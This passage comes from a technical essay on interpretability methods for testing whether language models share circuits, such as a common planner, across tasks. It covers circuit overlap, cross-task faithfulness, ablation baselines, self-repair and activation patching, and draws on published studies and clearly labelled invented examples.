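Neither baseline accounts for components that most tasks need, and Li and Subramani found that even circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. The GPT-2 researchers therefore looked at two further tasks, completing the end year of a war that began in 1732 and naming a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the circuit for years, three also appeared in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. Of the 16 in the circuit for capitals, four appeared in both. These overlaps are 17 to 25 per cent, whereas the 25 heads shared by the name and colour circuits make up 86 per cent of the name circuit and 89 per cent of the colour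 circuit. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the circuits for years and capitals contain many MLP blocks, while the researchers looked only for attention heads in the other two.

Most of the shared heads detect a repeated word or copy an answer from the prompt. In tasks M and W, heads like these would play a supporting role, and they would also appear in the circuits for the control tasks.

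### Repairing the colour circuit

The GPT-2 study also tested whether the shared heads worked in the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The three heads that steer the model away from the wrong name in the first task were active in the second, but they spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers made these heads divide their attention between the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when they changed only the three steering heads, and to 78.1 per cent when they changed only the fourth.

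The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours, so the gain in accuracy is partly a result of how the intervention was designed, especially for the fourth head, which acts directly on the output. The effect on the heads that copy the answer is more informative. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the circuit for names. This is evidence that part of the circuit works the same way in both tasks, which the count of 25 heads could not show.

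The overlap shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the top ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of job in the colour task, though they ranked outside its top ten. Four copied what they attended to and one suppressed it. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so the top ten can change completely between tasks while the method stays much the same.

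### Running one task on another task's circuit

IoU gives every edge the same weight, although a few edges may do most of the work. Cross-task faithfulness measures how much of the network's behaviour on task A survives when only the circuit found for task B is left intact. To calculate it, researchers run the network on a clean prompt from task A. Edges in B's circuit keep their values from this run, and all other edges take the values they had on the corrupted prompt from task A. If m(A←B) is the result of this mixed run,

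F(A, B) = average of [m(A←B) − m(x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)]

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts from task A. Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 in the mixed run. Then F is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that B's circuit preserves the whole preference for the right answer, and a value of 0 means that it preserves none of it. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

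Only the list of edges passes from task B to task A. If researchers run a route problem on the circuit for materials, every activation still comes from a route prompt. A high F(M, W) therefore shows that the edges that matter for materials also matter for routes. It doesn't show that they carry the same information in both tasks, or that a state from one task would be usable in the other.

Kisako and colleagues calculated F for ten tasks in five language models. The table gives part of their results for Qwen3-8B, using circuits made of the top 2.5 per cent of edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it was run on. In the spelling task, the model writes an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words without working it out. In one parsing task, it names the part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first. In the other, it names the main word of the innermost phrase in a short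 sentence.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Parsing a sum | Parsing a sentence | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
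| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words are nearly interchangeable, although the prompts share few tokens. Neither circuit works for choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers concluded that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits, and the broad pattern held at all three thresholds.

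The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for subject–verb agreement scores 0.24 on sums written in digits, 40 per cent of the score of the circuit found for those sums. Testing a random set of edges, with the same number in each layer, would show how much of that score any circuit of this size would reach.

The spelling circuit does even better on sums, with 0.48 against 0.60. Spelling out is close to a control task, because the model has to read the same expression but not calculate. Much of what the sums circuit contributes may therefore be supporting steps, such as reading the expression. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit included edges it didn't need, and its scores on other tasks did fall when they used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. This is a reason to calculate F for the control tasks' circuits too when comparing tasks M and W. If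 the circuit for reporting a stated road scores almost as well on route finding as the materials circuit does, the materials circuit's score doesn't show that it contains a shared planner.

The parsing tasks show that two tasks may have little in common inside a network even when they look related to a person. Working out 6 + 2 * 5 requires seeing that 2 * 5 comes first, but the circuit for finding that part scores only 0.24 on sums. The researchers suggest that the models may not calculate step by step.

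Every circuit in the table except the one for parsing a sentence scores at least 0.30 on parsing a sum. This may have to do with the researchers scoring only the first token of each answer, which meant the model could pass by ranking "2" above "6". When they scored the whole answer "2 * 5" instead, most of the language circuits did worse. Task M has the same problem if a town's name has several tokens, which is one reason to choose single-token names.

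Researchers often divide F(A, B) by F(A, A), the score of the task's own circuit, because that circuit may be incomplete. This can be misleading when F(A, A) is small. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for parsing a sum scored 0.24 on its own task, and the circuit for naming the category a word belongs to (a rose is a flower) scored 0.26 on parsing sums. Dividing gives 1.08, which makes the category circuit look better at parsing sums than the task's own circuit, but the undivided scores show that neither explains much.

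### When transfer works in only one direction

F(A, B) and F(B, A) can differ widely. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, and a model can fill a gap in one copy by looking at the other. In some proteins the copies are identical, and in others mutations have changed up to half of the amino acids. In ESM-3, the circuit found for inexact copies worked at least as well on exact copies as the circuit found for exact copies, but the circuits for exact copies did not fully recover the model's performance on inexact ones.

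The researchers concluded that the model has one core mechanism for repeats and adds to it when the copies differ. The circuit for inexact copies contained most components of the other circuits, along with neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. It was also larger, at about 17 per cent of the model's components compared with 14 per cent, and a larger circuit has an advantage on any task. Adding random components to the smaller circuit until the sizes matched would show how much of the difference is due to size.

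The circuit for a planning task should also work on its control task, but the control task's circuit should fail at planning. For example, the network has to read the roads to find a route, so the circuit for route finding should also work for reporting a single road. If M and W share a planner, the circuit for each should also work well on the other, provided that the problems are equally hard.

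Two-way transfer is uncommon even between versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of words used, and compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in seven. The study counted a transfer as failed if a circuit from one version did worse on the other than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of these failures may be small. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs came from one task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains. In all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions.

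Some failures in the box task were large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Changing a fact's position in the prompt changed which edges mattered. If the useful links came early in task M and late in task W, the circuits might fail to transfer even if the network used the same planner for both. This is another reason to list the links in random order.

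IoU was a poor predictor of these outcomes. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither, so overlap alone could not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer.

Rai and colleagues also show why researchers should not look for a shared planner by pooling tasks. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found for each task separately. Yet the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the separate box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. In the mixed circuit, 28 per cent of the edges were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent were only in the box circuit. The search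 had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Pooling tasks M and W could likewise produce a single circuit that works for both, even if the network has two separate planners.

### When the network often fails at one task

A network may have a suitable mechanism but not use it on some problems. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian. They defined the circuit for each format as the 1 per cent of MLP units with the highest scores. The average overlap with the digit circuit, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 0.145 for the English circuit, 0.078 for the Spanish and 0.069 for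 the Italian.

Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.005. The English IoU is almost 30 times that, which means that each circuit shares about a quarter of its units with the other.

Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75). The researchers also added up the scores of the digit circuit's units on each problem in words. In most models, this total was higher for problems that the model got right. The model almost always failed when the total was low, but it also often failed when the total was high.

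The average overlap may therefore be low because the models often failed to use the mechanism they had on sums in words, and not because they had a second one. Kisako and colleagues may have found such good transfer between digits and words partly because their model, Qwen3-8B, solved 77 per cent of the sums in words, but the two studies also defined and compared their circuits differently.

This is another reason to match accuracy on tasks M and W. Researchers could also add up the scores of the route circuit's components on each materials problem. If the network tends to solve the problems on which these components matter most, that would support a shared mechanism, especially if the scores of the control circuit's components didn't predict success equally well.

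### Answers in the same form

Two tasks can share components simply because they have the same possible answers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, researchers gave the model Pythia-410M long rows of the letters B and C, and looked for heads through which the number of each letter affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave it 16 short reports on, for example, whether something was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. The model answered 77.2 per cent of these questions correctly. Removing the eight heads found with the letters lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by only 0.8 points. Removing eight heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

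The random sets show that the layers alone don't explain the effect. But the eight heads may only help produce "yes" and "no". This is a serious possibility because the researchers intervened only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

A further experiment on the letters makes this more plausible. The researchers changed the pair of answers and searched for the heads again. The IoU with the heads for the original answers, "various" and "successful", was 0.61 for "yes" and "no", 0.39 for "A" and "B", and 0.24 for "cat" and "dog". The evidence was the same each time, so these differences came from the answers.

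Tasks M and W use different answer formats, which guards against overlap that comes only from producing the same kind of answer. But the different formats may hide real overlap if part of the planner is closely tied to the answer format. Researchers could run a second version in which both tasks label the options with letters and the model answers with a letter. If the circuits for M and W overlap strongly only in that version, the shared components probably have more to do with the letters than with planning.

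### Why copied planners look separate

Suppose the circuits for M and W each have 1,000 edges and share 600. Their IoU is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Suppose also that 600 edges of each circuit, including 450 of the shared ones, appear in the circuits for the control tasks. Removing these leaves each circuit with 400 edges, of which 150 are shared, and the IoU falls to 150/650, or 0.23. To interpret this figure, researchers need the IoU of random circuits matched by layer, perhaps 0.03, and that of two circuits found for task M from different sets of prompts, perhaps 0.7. With these invented numbers, the circuits for M and W would overlap far more than random circuits but far less than two circuits for the same task.

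If the network has copied planners, the remaining overlap should be close to the random figure. IoU counts a component as shared only if it appears in both circuits, so two separate sets of heads add nothing to it even if they carry out the same algorithm. Cross-task faithfulness will also be low. When researchers run a route problem on the materials circuit, the edges of the materials planner keep their clean values, but the route planner works with values from the corrupted prompt. It therefore plans a route to Garth when the clean prompt asks for Fenn. Both measures would give these same results if the two planners used entirely different algorithms.

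Low overlap does not establish that the network has two planners. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits for the name task that both solve it perfectly but have an IoU of only 4.1 per cent. If a search can return such different circuits for one task, it may also return different parts of a single planner for M and W. Repeating the search on the same task helps to reveal this problem, but only if the search can find the alternatives. A method that ranks edges by score will tend to return the same circuit each time.

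If the overlap remained high after comparison with control tasks, and transfer worked in both directions, the results would be harder to explain by the network having a separate copy of the planner for each task. They would still not show what the shared components compute, a limit that de Varda and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

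## Ablating the shared components

Removing the components that appear in both circuits can show whether both tasks depend on them. To find out whether those components carry out planning, researchers also need to look at which problems the network gets wrong without them.

### Three sets and a control

Li and Subramani divide the components of two tasks' circuits into three sets. The shared set contains the components in both circuits, and the other two sets each contain the components found only in one task's circuit. Suppose the circuits for routes (task M) and materials (task W) have 40 attention heads each, and 25 heads appear in both. The shared set then has 25 heads, and the M-only and W-only sets have 15 each. Researchers ablate one set at a time and measure accuracy on M, on W and on the control tasks.

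If the network uses one planner for both tasks, ablating the 25 shared heads should cause most of the damage to both. If it has a separate copy of the planner for each task, most of the damage should come from ablating the M-only heads in task M and the W-only heads in task W.

As in the experiment with the list-filtering heads, the damage from ablation has to be compared with a baseline. Li and Subramani draw a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Both counts have to match because MLP blocks are much more likely than heads to matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4 per cent of the components but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit.

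A control set from outside the circuit can't always match the circuit's numbers of heads and MLP blocks. In the main experiments, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so the control set can contain only heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks. Some of the extra damage from removing these circuits may therefore come from losing MLP blocks in general. For tasks M and W, researchers could ablate only heads in both sets, or ablate neurons, which are numerous enough to match.

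Ablating control sets of units can overturn a result. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) selected the units that responded most strongly either to problems about other people's thoughts or to mathematics. Removing these units did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units, and even removing the units that responded least affected performance. Removing the mathematics units also did more harm on the problems about other people's thoughts than removing the units chosen for those problems.

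### What to put in a component's place

The two usual ways to ablate an activation are zero ablation, which replaces it with zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over many prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces it with a constant chosen to keep the network's loss as low as possible.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to a value it may rarely produce in normal use. Later components read from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb others that matter, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out. Mean ablation also removes less of the supporting computation in a test for planning, provided researchers compute the average on the task they are testing. Suppose a head's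 output encodes both that the answer should be a town and which branch to take. Averaging it over many route problems preserves the first signal, because it is the same in every prompt, and blurs the second, because it varies.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If a component's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, replacing it with the value v amounts to a dose of

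λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

The dose λ is 1 if the activation keeps its original value, −1 if it takes the partner's value, and 0 if it is halfway between them. Suppose the activation is 3 when the left branch is correct and 1 when the right branch is. On a left-branch problem, setting it to zero gives λ = 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, so the component signals "right" more strongly than it does on a right-branch problem. On a right-branch problem, setting it to zero gives λ = 2, which strengthens the correct signal. Zero ablation would therefore make the component seem to matter only on left-branch problems. Replacing the activation with its average, 2, gives a dose of 0 in both cases.

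### How specific the circuits are

Li and Subramani studied five models with up to four billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and answering an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of units by attribution score. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

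They measured how much a circuit matters by its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network

If the network scores 80 per cent intact, 70 per cent without the control set and 30 per cent without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5.

A circuit can be necessary for one task and just as necessary for every other. The specificity gap therefore compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the others. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy task A loses when researchers ablate the circuit for task B, and there are n tasks,

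gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − [1/(n − 1)] × Σ Δ(A, B), summed over every task B other than A

The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks. The researchers found the circuits with two methods. One is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The other is relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to keep the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

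| Units | Attribution method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Edge attribution | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Edge attribution | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

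For heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The gap of 5.4 points comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, compared with at most 1.1 in the other three models. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. The overall pattern was similar under zero and mean ablation.

The researchers got a similar result when they split pairs of circuits into the three sets, keeping only heads and blocks that had been selected on every prompt. Removing the shared set did the most damage on every task except addition, and removing the A-only set usually hurt the other tasks about as much as task A, or more. The exception was the addition-only set, whose removal eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

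All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. These 17 look more like supporting components than a shared method. One of the heads gives 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, especially to digits in sums and names in sentences. Such a head could help with M and W by bringing the relevant words to the position where the network answers, without doing any planning.

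The two attribution methods often selected different heads and blocks for the same task, and their circuits had an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found by edge attribution, averaged 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Researchers looking for a shared planner should ablate the shared set from each method, and be cautious if ablating only one of the sets damages planning.

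Neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is that the selected neurons mostly changed from one prompt to the next. A task's circuit typically covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected on any one prompt. In an experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features selected on at least half of the name task's prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the features selected for each individual prompt made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between prompts. If a network likewise used different features to plan on different graphs, the circuit for M would contain mainly what all route prompts share, and ablating it would leave the planning features largely intact.

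### Reuse that is real

A small specificity gap could come from shared computation rather than a failure of the method. Li and Subramani suggest that training may produce general operations that many tasks use, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and that this reuse may help a model generalise. A shared planner would be such an operation, so a small difference between the effects of removing M's circuit and removing W's would be evidence for one.

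The specificity gap can hide this because it averages the losses from removing other tasks' circuits. Suppose tasks M and W share a planner, and M loses 48 points without its own circuit, 45 without W's, and 5 without the control task's. Its gap is 48 − 25 = 23 points. If the circuits shared only support machinery, the three losses might be 48, 45 and 46, for a gap of 2.5. With copied planners, they might be 48, 5 and 5, for a gap of 43. A shared planner therefore produces an intermediate gap, which could have many other causes, so researchers should report each pair of tasks separately.

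Researchers should also test each pair in both directions, because the effects can differ. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the features for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100 per cent in most cases, but removing those for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62 to 73 per cent.

None of Li and Subramani's six tasks requires several steps, and they caution that larger models may behave differently. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons with those from an alternative prompt. Accuracy on the other tasks then fell by an average of 25.9 per cent within the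 same domain and 2.5 per cent in other domains. For formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), the figures were 32.0 and 3.0 per cent.

So neurons in much larger models are still fairly specific, but to a domain more than to a single task. The route and materials tasks would probably both count as formal reasoning, so an ablation could damage both by removing neurons used throughout that domain. The control tasks should therefore include another kind of formal reasoning, such as arithmetic.

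### Lesions in recurrent networks

Earlier work on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, offers an example of stronger evidence of reuse. Yang and colleagues trained one such network on 20 related tasks and found that silencing a group of units impaired performance on the tasks that involved a particular computation but not on the others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

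The researchers trained networks on 15 tasks based on experiments with humans and animals. In one task, the network received a direction, remembered it during a delay and then responded in the same direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specified the task. They grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each phase of each task, then set the output of one group at a time to zero.

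Silencing one group damaged only the tasks with a delayed response. In both memory tasks, the network still registered the direction almost normally but could no longer turn its memory into a response. Silencing a different group disrupted responses in the opposite direction but had little effect on those in the same direction. The damage therefore depended on the operation being performed, both across tasks and across the phases of a single task.

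The researchers also had evidence besides the lesions that the tasks shared a computation. When they gradually changed the input from one memory task to the other, the ring of stable states that stored the direction shifted smoothly without breaking up. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared such structures, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing. After training a network on the other 14 tasks, the researchers could teach it to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one by training only the weights of the new task's input.

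These tasks were built from a small set of common operations, and none of them requires planning. The findings also depended on the type of unit. In networks whose units could take negative values, similar groups were each spread across many units, so silencing individual units would not have isolated them. The same may be true of neurons in language models. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) identified the weights that networks needed for particular functions and found that common types of network did not reuse them even when they could have.

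### Damage that grows with depth

When a language model names the first road to take, researchers can compare the damage from ablation across path lengths, since the task has no separate phases to compare. Planning should matter more on longer paths, so if the shared heads plan, removing them should hurt performance much more at four steps than at one in both M and W. Removing them should do little harm to the control tasks at any length.

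The following results are invented. Three roads (or reactions) lead out of each start, so choosing one at random gives 33 per cent accuracy. The last row shows possible results for task M if the shared heads were only support machinery.

| Case | One step, intact → ablated | Four steps, intact → ablated | Loss at one step | Loss at four steps | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared planner, task M | 97% → 94% | 88% → 40% | 3 points | 48 points | 45 points |
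| Shared planner, task W | 96% → 93% | 85% → 42% | 3 points | 43 points | 40 points |
| Support machinery, task M | 97% → 52% | 88% → 40% | 45 points | 48 points | 3 points |

The excess loss is the loss at four steps minus the loss at one step. Task M ends at 40 per cent in both cases, so an experiment with only four-step problems couldn't distinguish a planner from support machinery. With 200 problems at each depth, the excess loss would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 3 points in the last row could be noise, but the 45 and 40 points could not.

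A longer route also gives the network more chances to misread a link, but this doesn't explain a fall to 40 per cent. At one step, the ablated network keeps 94/97 of its accuracy on M, or 96.9 per cent. If each of four steps carried the same independent risk, accuracy on M would be 88 × 0.969⁴, or about 78 per cent, and accuracy on W would be about 75 per cent. Even if the network had to read all 12 links on three four-link branches, accuracy on M would only fall to about 60 per cent.

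The control task should use the same long lists as the four-step problems. If the network can still report a single stated road from those lists, the prompt's length isn't causing the damage. The stricter control, where the network joins links without choosing between branches, should also extend to four roads. If the damage grows just as quickly in that control, the shared heads may only join links, a part of planning that other tasks also use.

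*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which the damage from ablation should depend on depth. The network has six layers with one attention head each. It learned to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to one of its end points, and solved 99.7 per cent of new trees. It starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. To confirm this, the researchers replaced a head's output with the same head's output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant level. Performance remained close to normal for paths of up to five links.

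In such a network, removing a late head should not affect short paths, but should cause sudden failure once paths reach a certain length. This suggests a more demanding test for M and W. If removing one head breaks both tasks on paths of three or more steps, and removing another breaks both on paths of four or more, the match would be hard to attribute to general damage. The pattern may be less clear on long paths, because Brinkmann's network also climbed from several other nodes in parallel and joined the partial paths when a path was too long for one climb.

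### Other reasons the damage might grow

Ablating support machinery can also do more damage at greater depth, because a network is usually less certain about harder problems. Suppose the shared heads add 4 logits to the correct answer's lead at every depth. Ablating them cuts the lead from 6 to 2 on a one-step problem, and the answer stays correct. On a four-step problem, the lead falls from 3 to −1, and the network chooses the wrong road. Accuracy would fall mainly at four steps even though the heads contribute equally at both depths. Researchers should therefore also report how many logits the lead falls by, since that drop should grow with depth if the heads are a planner. They could also add a control question that is as hard for the intact network as a four-step route, such as finding one road in a very long list.

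When accuracy is already low, there is little left to lose. If the intact network solves 60 per cent of six-step problems, a complete loss of planning would cost it only about 27 points, because guessing still gives 33 per cent. That is less than the 48 points lost at four steps. It helps to calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses:

(intact − ablated) / (intact − chance)

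For M, this is 5 per cent at one step and 88 per cent at four. In the support-machinery case, it is 71 per cent at one step and 88 per cent at four. Ablation is uninformative when accuracy starts at chance, as it did for Gemma 2 2B on the logical expressions in Li and Subramani's study (51 per cent with two possible answers).

Backup components can also compensate for the ablated ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and on some it overcorrected.

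Ahmad and colleagues dispute that these components switch on in response to damage. They argue that many are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time, so their opposition weakens as the signal does. They tested this on true and false statements in four models, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. As they varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the correct answer's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. These results are limited evidence about language models in general, because they come mostly from one kind of question and from units chosen for their connection with words for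 truth and falsity.

Under either account, self-repair can distort the depth test. If the shared heads only support planning, and the remaining components can compensate for their loss on one-step problems but not on four-step ones, the damage will look like the loss of a planner. If the shared heads are the planner and the remaining components can replace it, the heads will look unimportant. To check for this, researchers could search for the circuit again in the ablated network, remove what they find and see whether the remaining ability disappears.

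Removing the shared heads can also have too little effect because the network needs them only in combination with other heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with language disorders such as aphasia. Several pairs of sets found on two different tasks overlapped more than expected by chance. But removing only the shared heads never produced the effect, and only one of 18 sets produced it on both tasks. If removing the 25 shared heads leaves M and W intact, researchers should therefore also remove them together with the M-only heads, and then with the W-only heads.

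### Legal but short-sighted mistakes

The wrong answers can also show what the network has lost. After the ablation in the example, it gets 60 of every 100 four-step problems wrong in task M. Suppose 55 of those 60 answers name another town with a direct road from the start. Those answers are legal, so the network can still read the list and produce the right kind of answer. If it often named towns it couldn't reach in one move, or words that weren't towns, the ablation would probably have damaged support machinery.

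A network may also fall back on a simpler rule. When a path was too long for its usual method, the network studied by Brinkmann and colleagues checked whether the next nodes were end points of the tree, so it could rule out any that weren't the goal. A language model without its planner might similarly avoid a road that stops at the next town but take one that stops three towns later. Researchers can test this by placing dead ends at different distances. If the model avoids only the near ones, that would suggest it has lost its ability to look ahead.

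Losing the destination would also lead to legal but wrong answers. But the network would then fail on one-step problems too, because it needs the destination to choose among the three neighbouring towns. In the example, the ablated network still solves 94 per cent of one-step problems.

The network may not have a single planner even if both tasks show short-sighted mistakes and damage that grows with depth. The same heads could work backwards from the goal on maps and forwards from the start on materials, and removing them would hurt performance on long problems in both tasks. Ablating individual neurons or features might separate the two methods, but only if the methods rely on different ones.

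## Patching activations from one task into another

Overlap and ablation can show that two tasks depend on the same components, but not that a state from one task means the same thing in the other. Researchers can test this by copying the activations that represent the goal from a run on materials (task W) into a run on routes (task M). If both tasks use one planner with one goal input, the network should name the first town on the way to the copied goal. This test is stronger than overlap because it predicts a specific new answer, which circuits that share heads for unrelated reasons would not tend to produce.

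### A goal that means something in both tasks

Fenn and rastite are both at the end of the left branch in the two-branch graph, but the prompts don't include this information. The branches have the same shape and the links come in random order, so only the names distinguish Fenn from Garth. A single planner might therefore store the goal as "Fenn" in one task and as "rastite" in the other. Copying "rastite" into a prompt about towns would then have no sensible effect, because no road leads to a place with that name.

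The prompts need to describe the goal in a way that works in both tasks. Researchers could give each end of the graph a colour and ask for the first step towards the blue, green or red one. The graph should have three branches because, with only two, any disturbance that stopped the network from making its original choice would send it down the other branch, which would look like a successful patch.

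| | Donor run (task W) | Recipient run (task M) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | The blue material (rastite) | The green town (Garth) |
| Answer without a patch | 4, the number of the reaction that makes pellin | Colm |
| Predicted answer after the patch | – | Bram, on the way to the blue town (Fenn) |

The donor prompt does not contain the word "Bram", and the donor run's answer is a number. A patch that only copied the donor's answer would make the network reply "4", which is easy to recognise as a failure.

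### Finding the goal site

Researchers first search for the goal site within task W. They take two prompts with the same reactions but different goal colours, copy activations from the first prompt's run into the second's, and look for places where this changes the second run's answer to the one that suits the first prompt's goal.

A useful place to patch lies between the first and last layers, for example at the last position of the prompt, after information about the goal has arrived there but before the network has chosen an answer. In the first layer, the activation at the word "blue" is little more than the word itself, so copying it into task M amounts to rewriting the question. Any network that can do task M would then head for the blue town, whatever planners it has. In the last layers, the activation may already contain the number of the chosen reaction.

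Sen Sharma and colleagues found such a range in Llama-70B, which has 80 layers. They copied the whole residual stream at the last two positions of one list prompt into a prompt with a new list, one layer at a time. When they patched between about layers 30 and 55, the model picked the item in the new list that met the copied condition in up to about 70 per cent of cases. After layer 60, the patch carried over the final answer from the original list instead.

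Copying a single head's query state often had too weak an effect, partly because the other filter heads still held the original condition. The researchers therefore trained an on/off switch for each head to find a small group of heads whose query states worked when copied together. They could choose this group using only prompts from task W and then use the same group on task M, so success on task M could not result from selecting heads that worked there.

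### Donor controls

An answer can fit the copied goal without any transfer, because the network sometimes makes mistakes and a patch can cause more. Researchers therefore need two comparisons. The first uses a same-task donor, another run of task M with the blue town as its goal, to show how well the swap can work at this site. The second uses a control donor from the control task for W. Its prompt contains the same reactions and mentions the blue material, but the task is only to give the number of one stated reaction.

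The following results are invented.

| Patch into task M | Heads for the donor's goal | Keeps its own goal | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| Same-task donor | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Task W donor | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Control donor | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Task W donor, shared components held fixed | 12% | 80% | 8% |

For control donors, the first column counts answers that head for the blue town. The transfer score places the result for task W on a scale from the control donors to the same-task donors:

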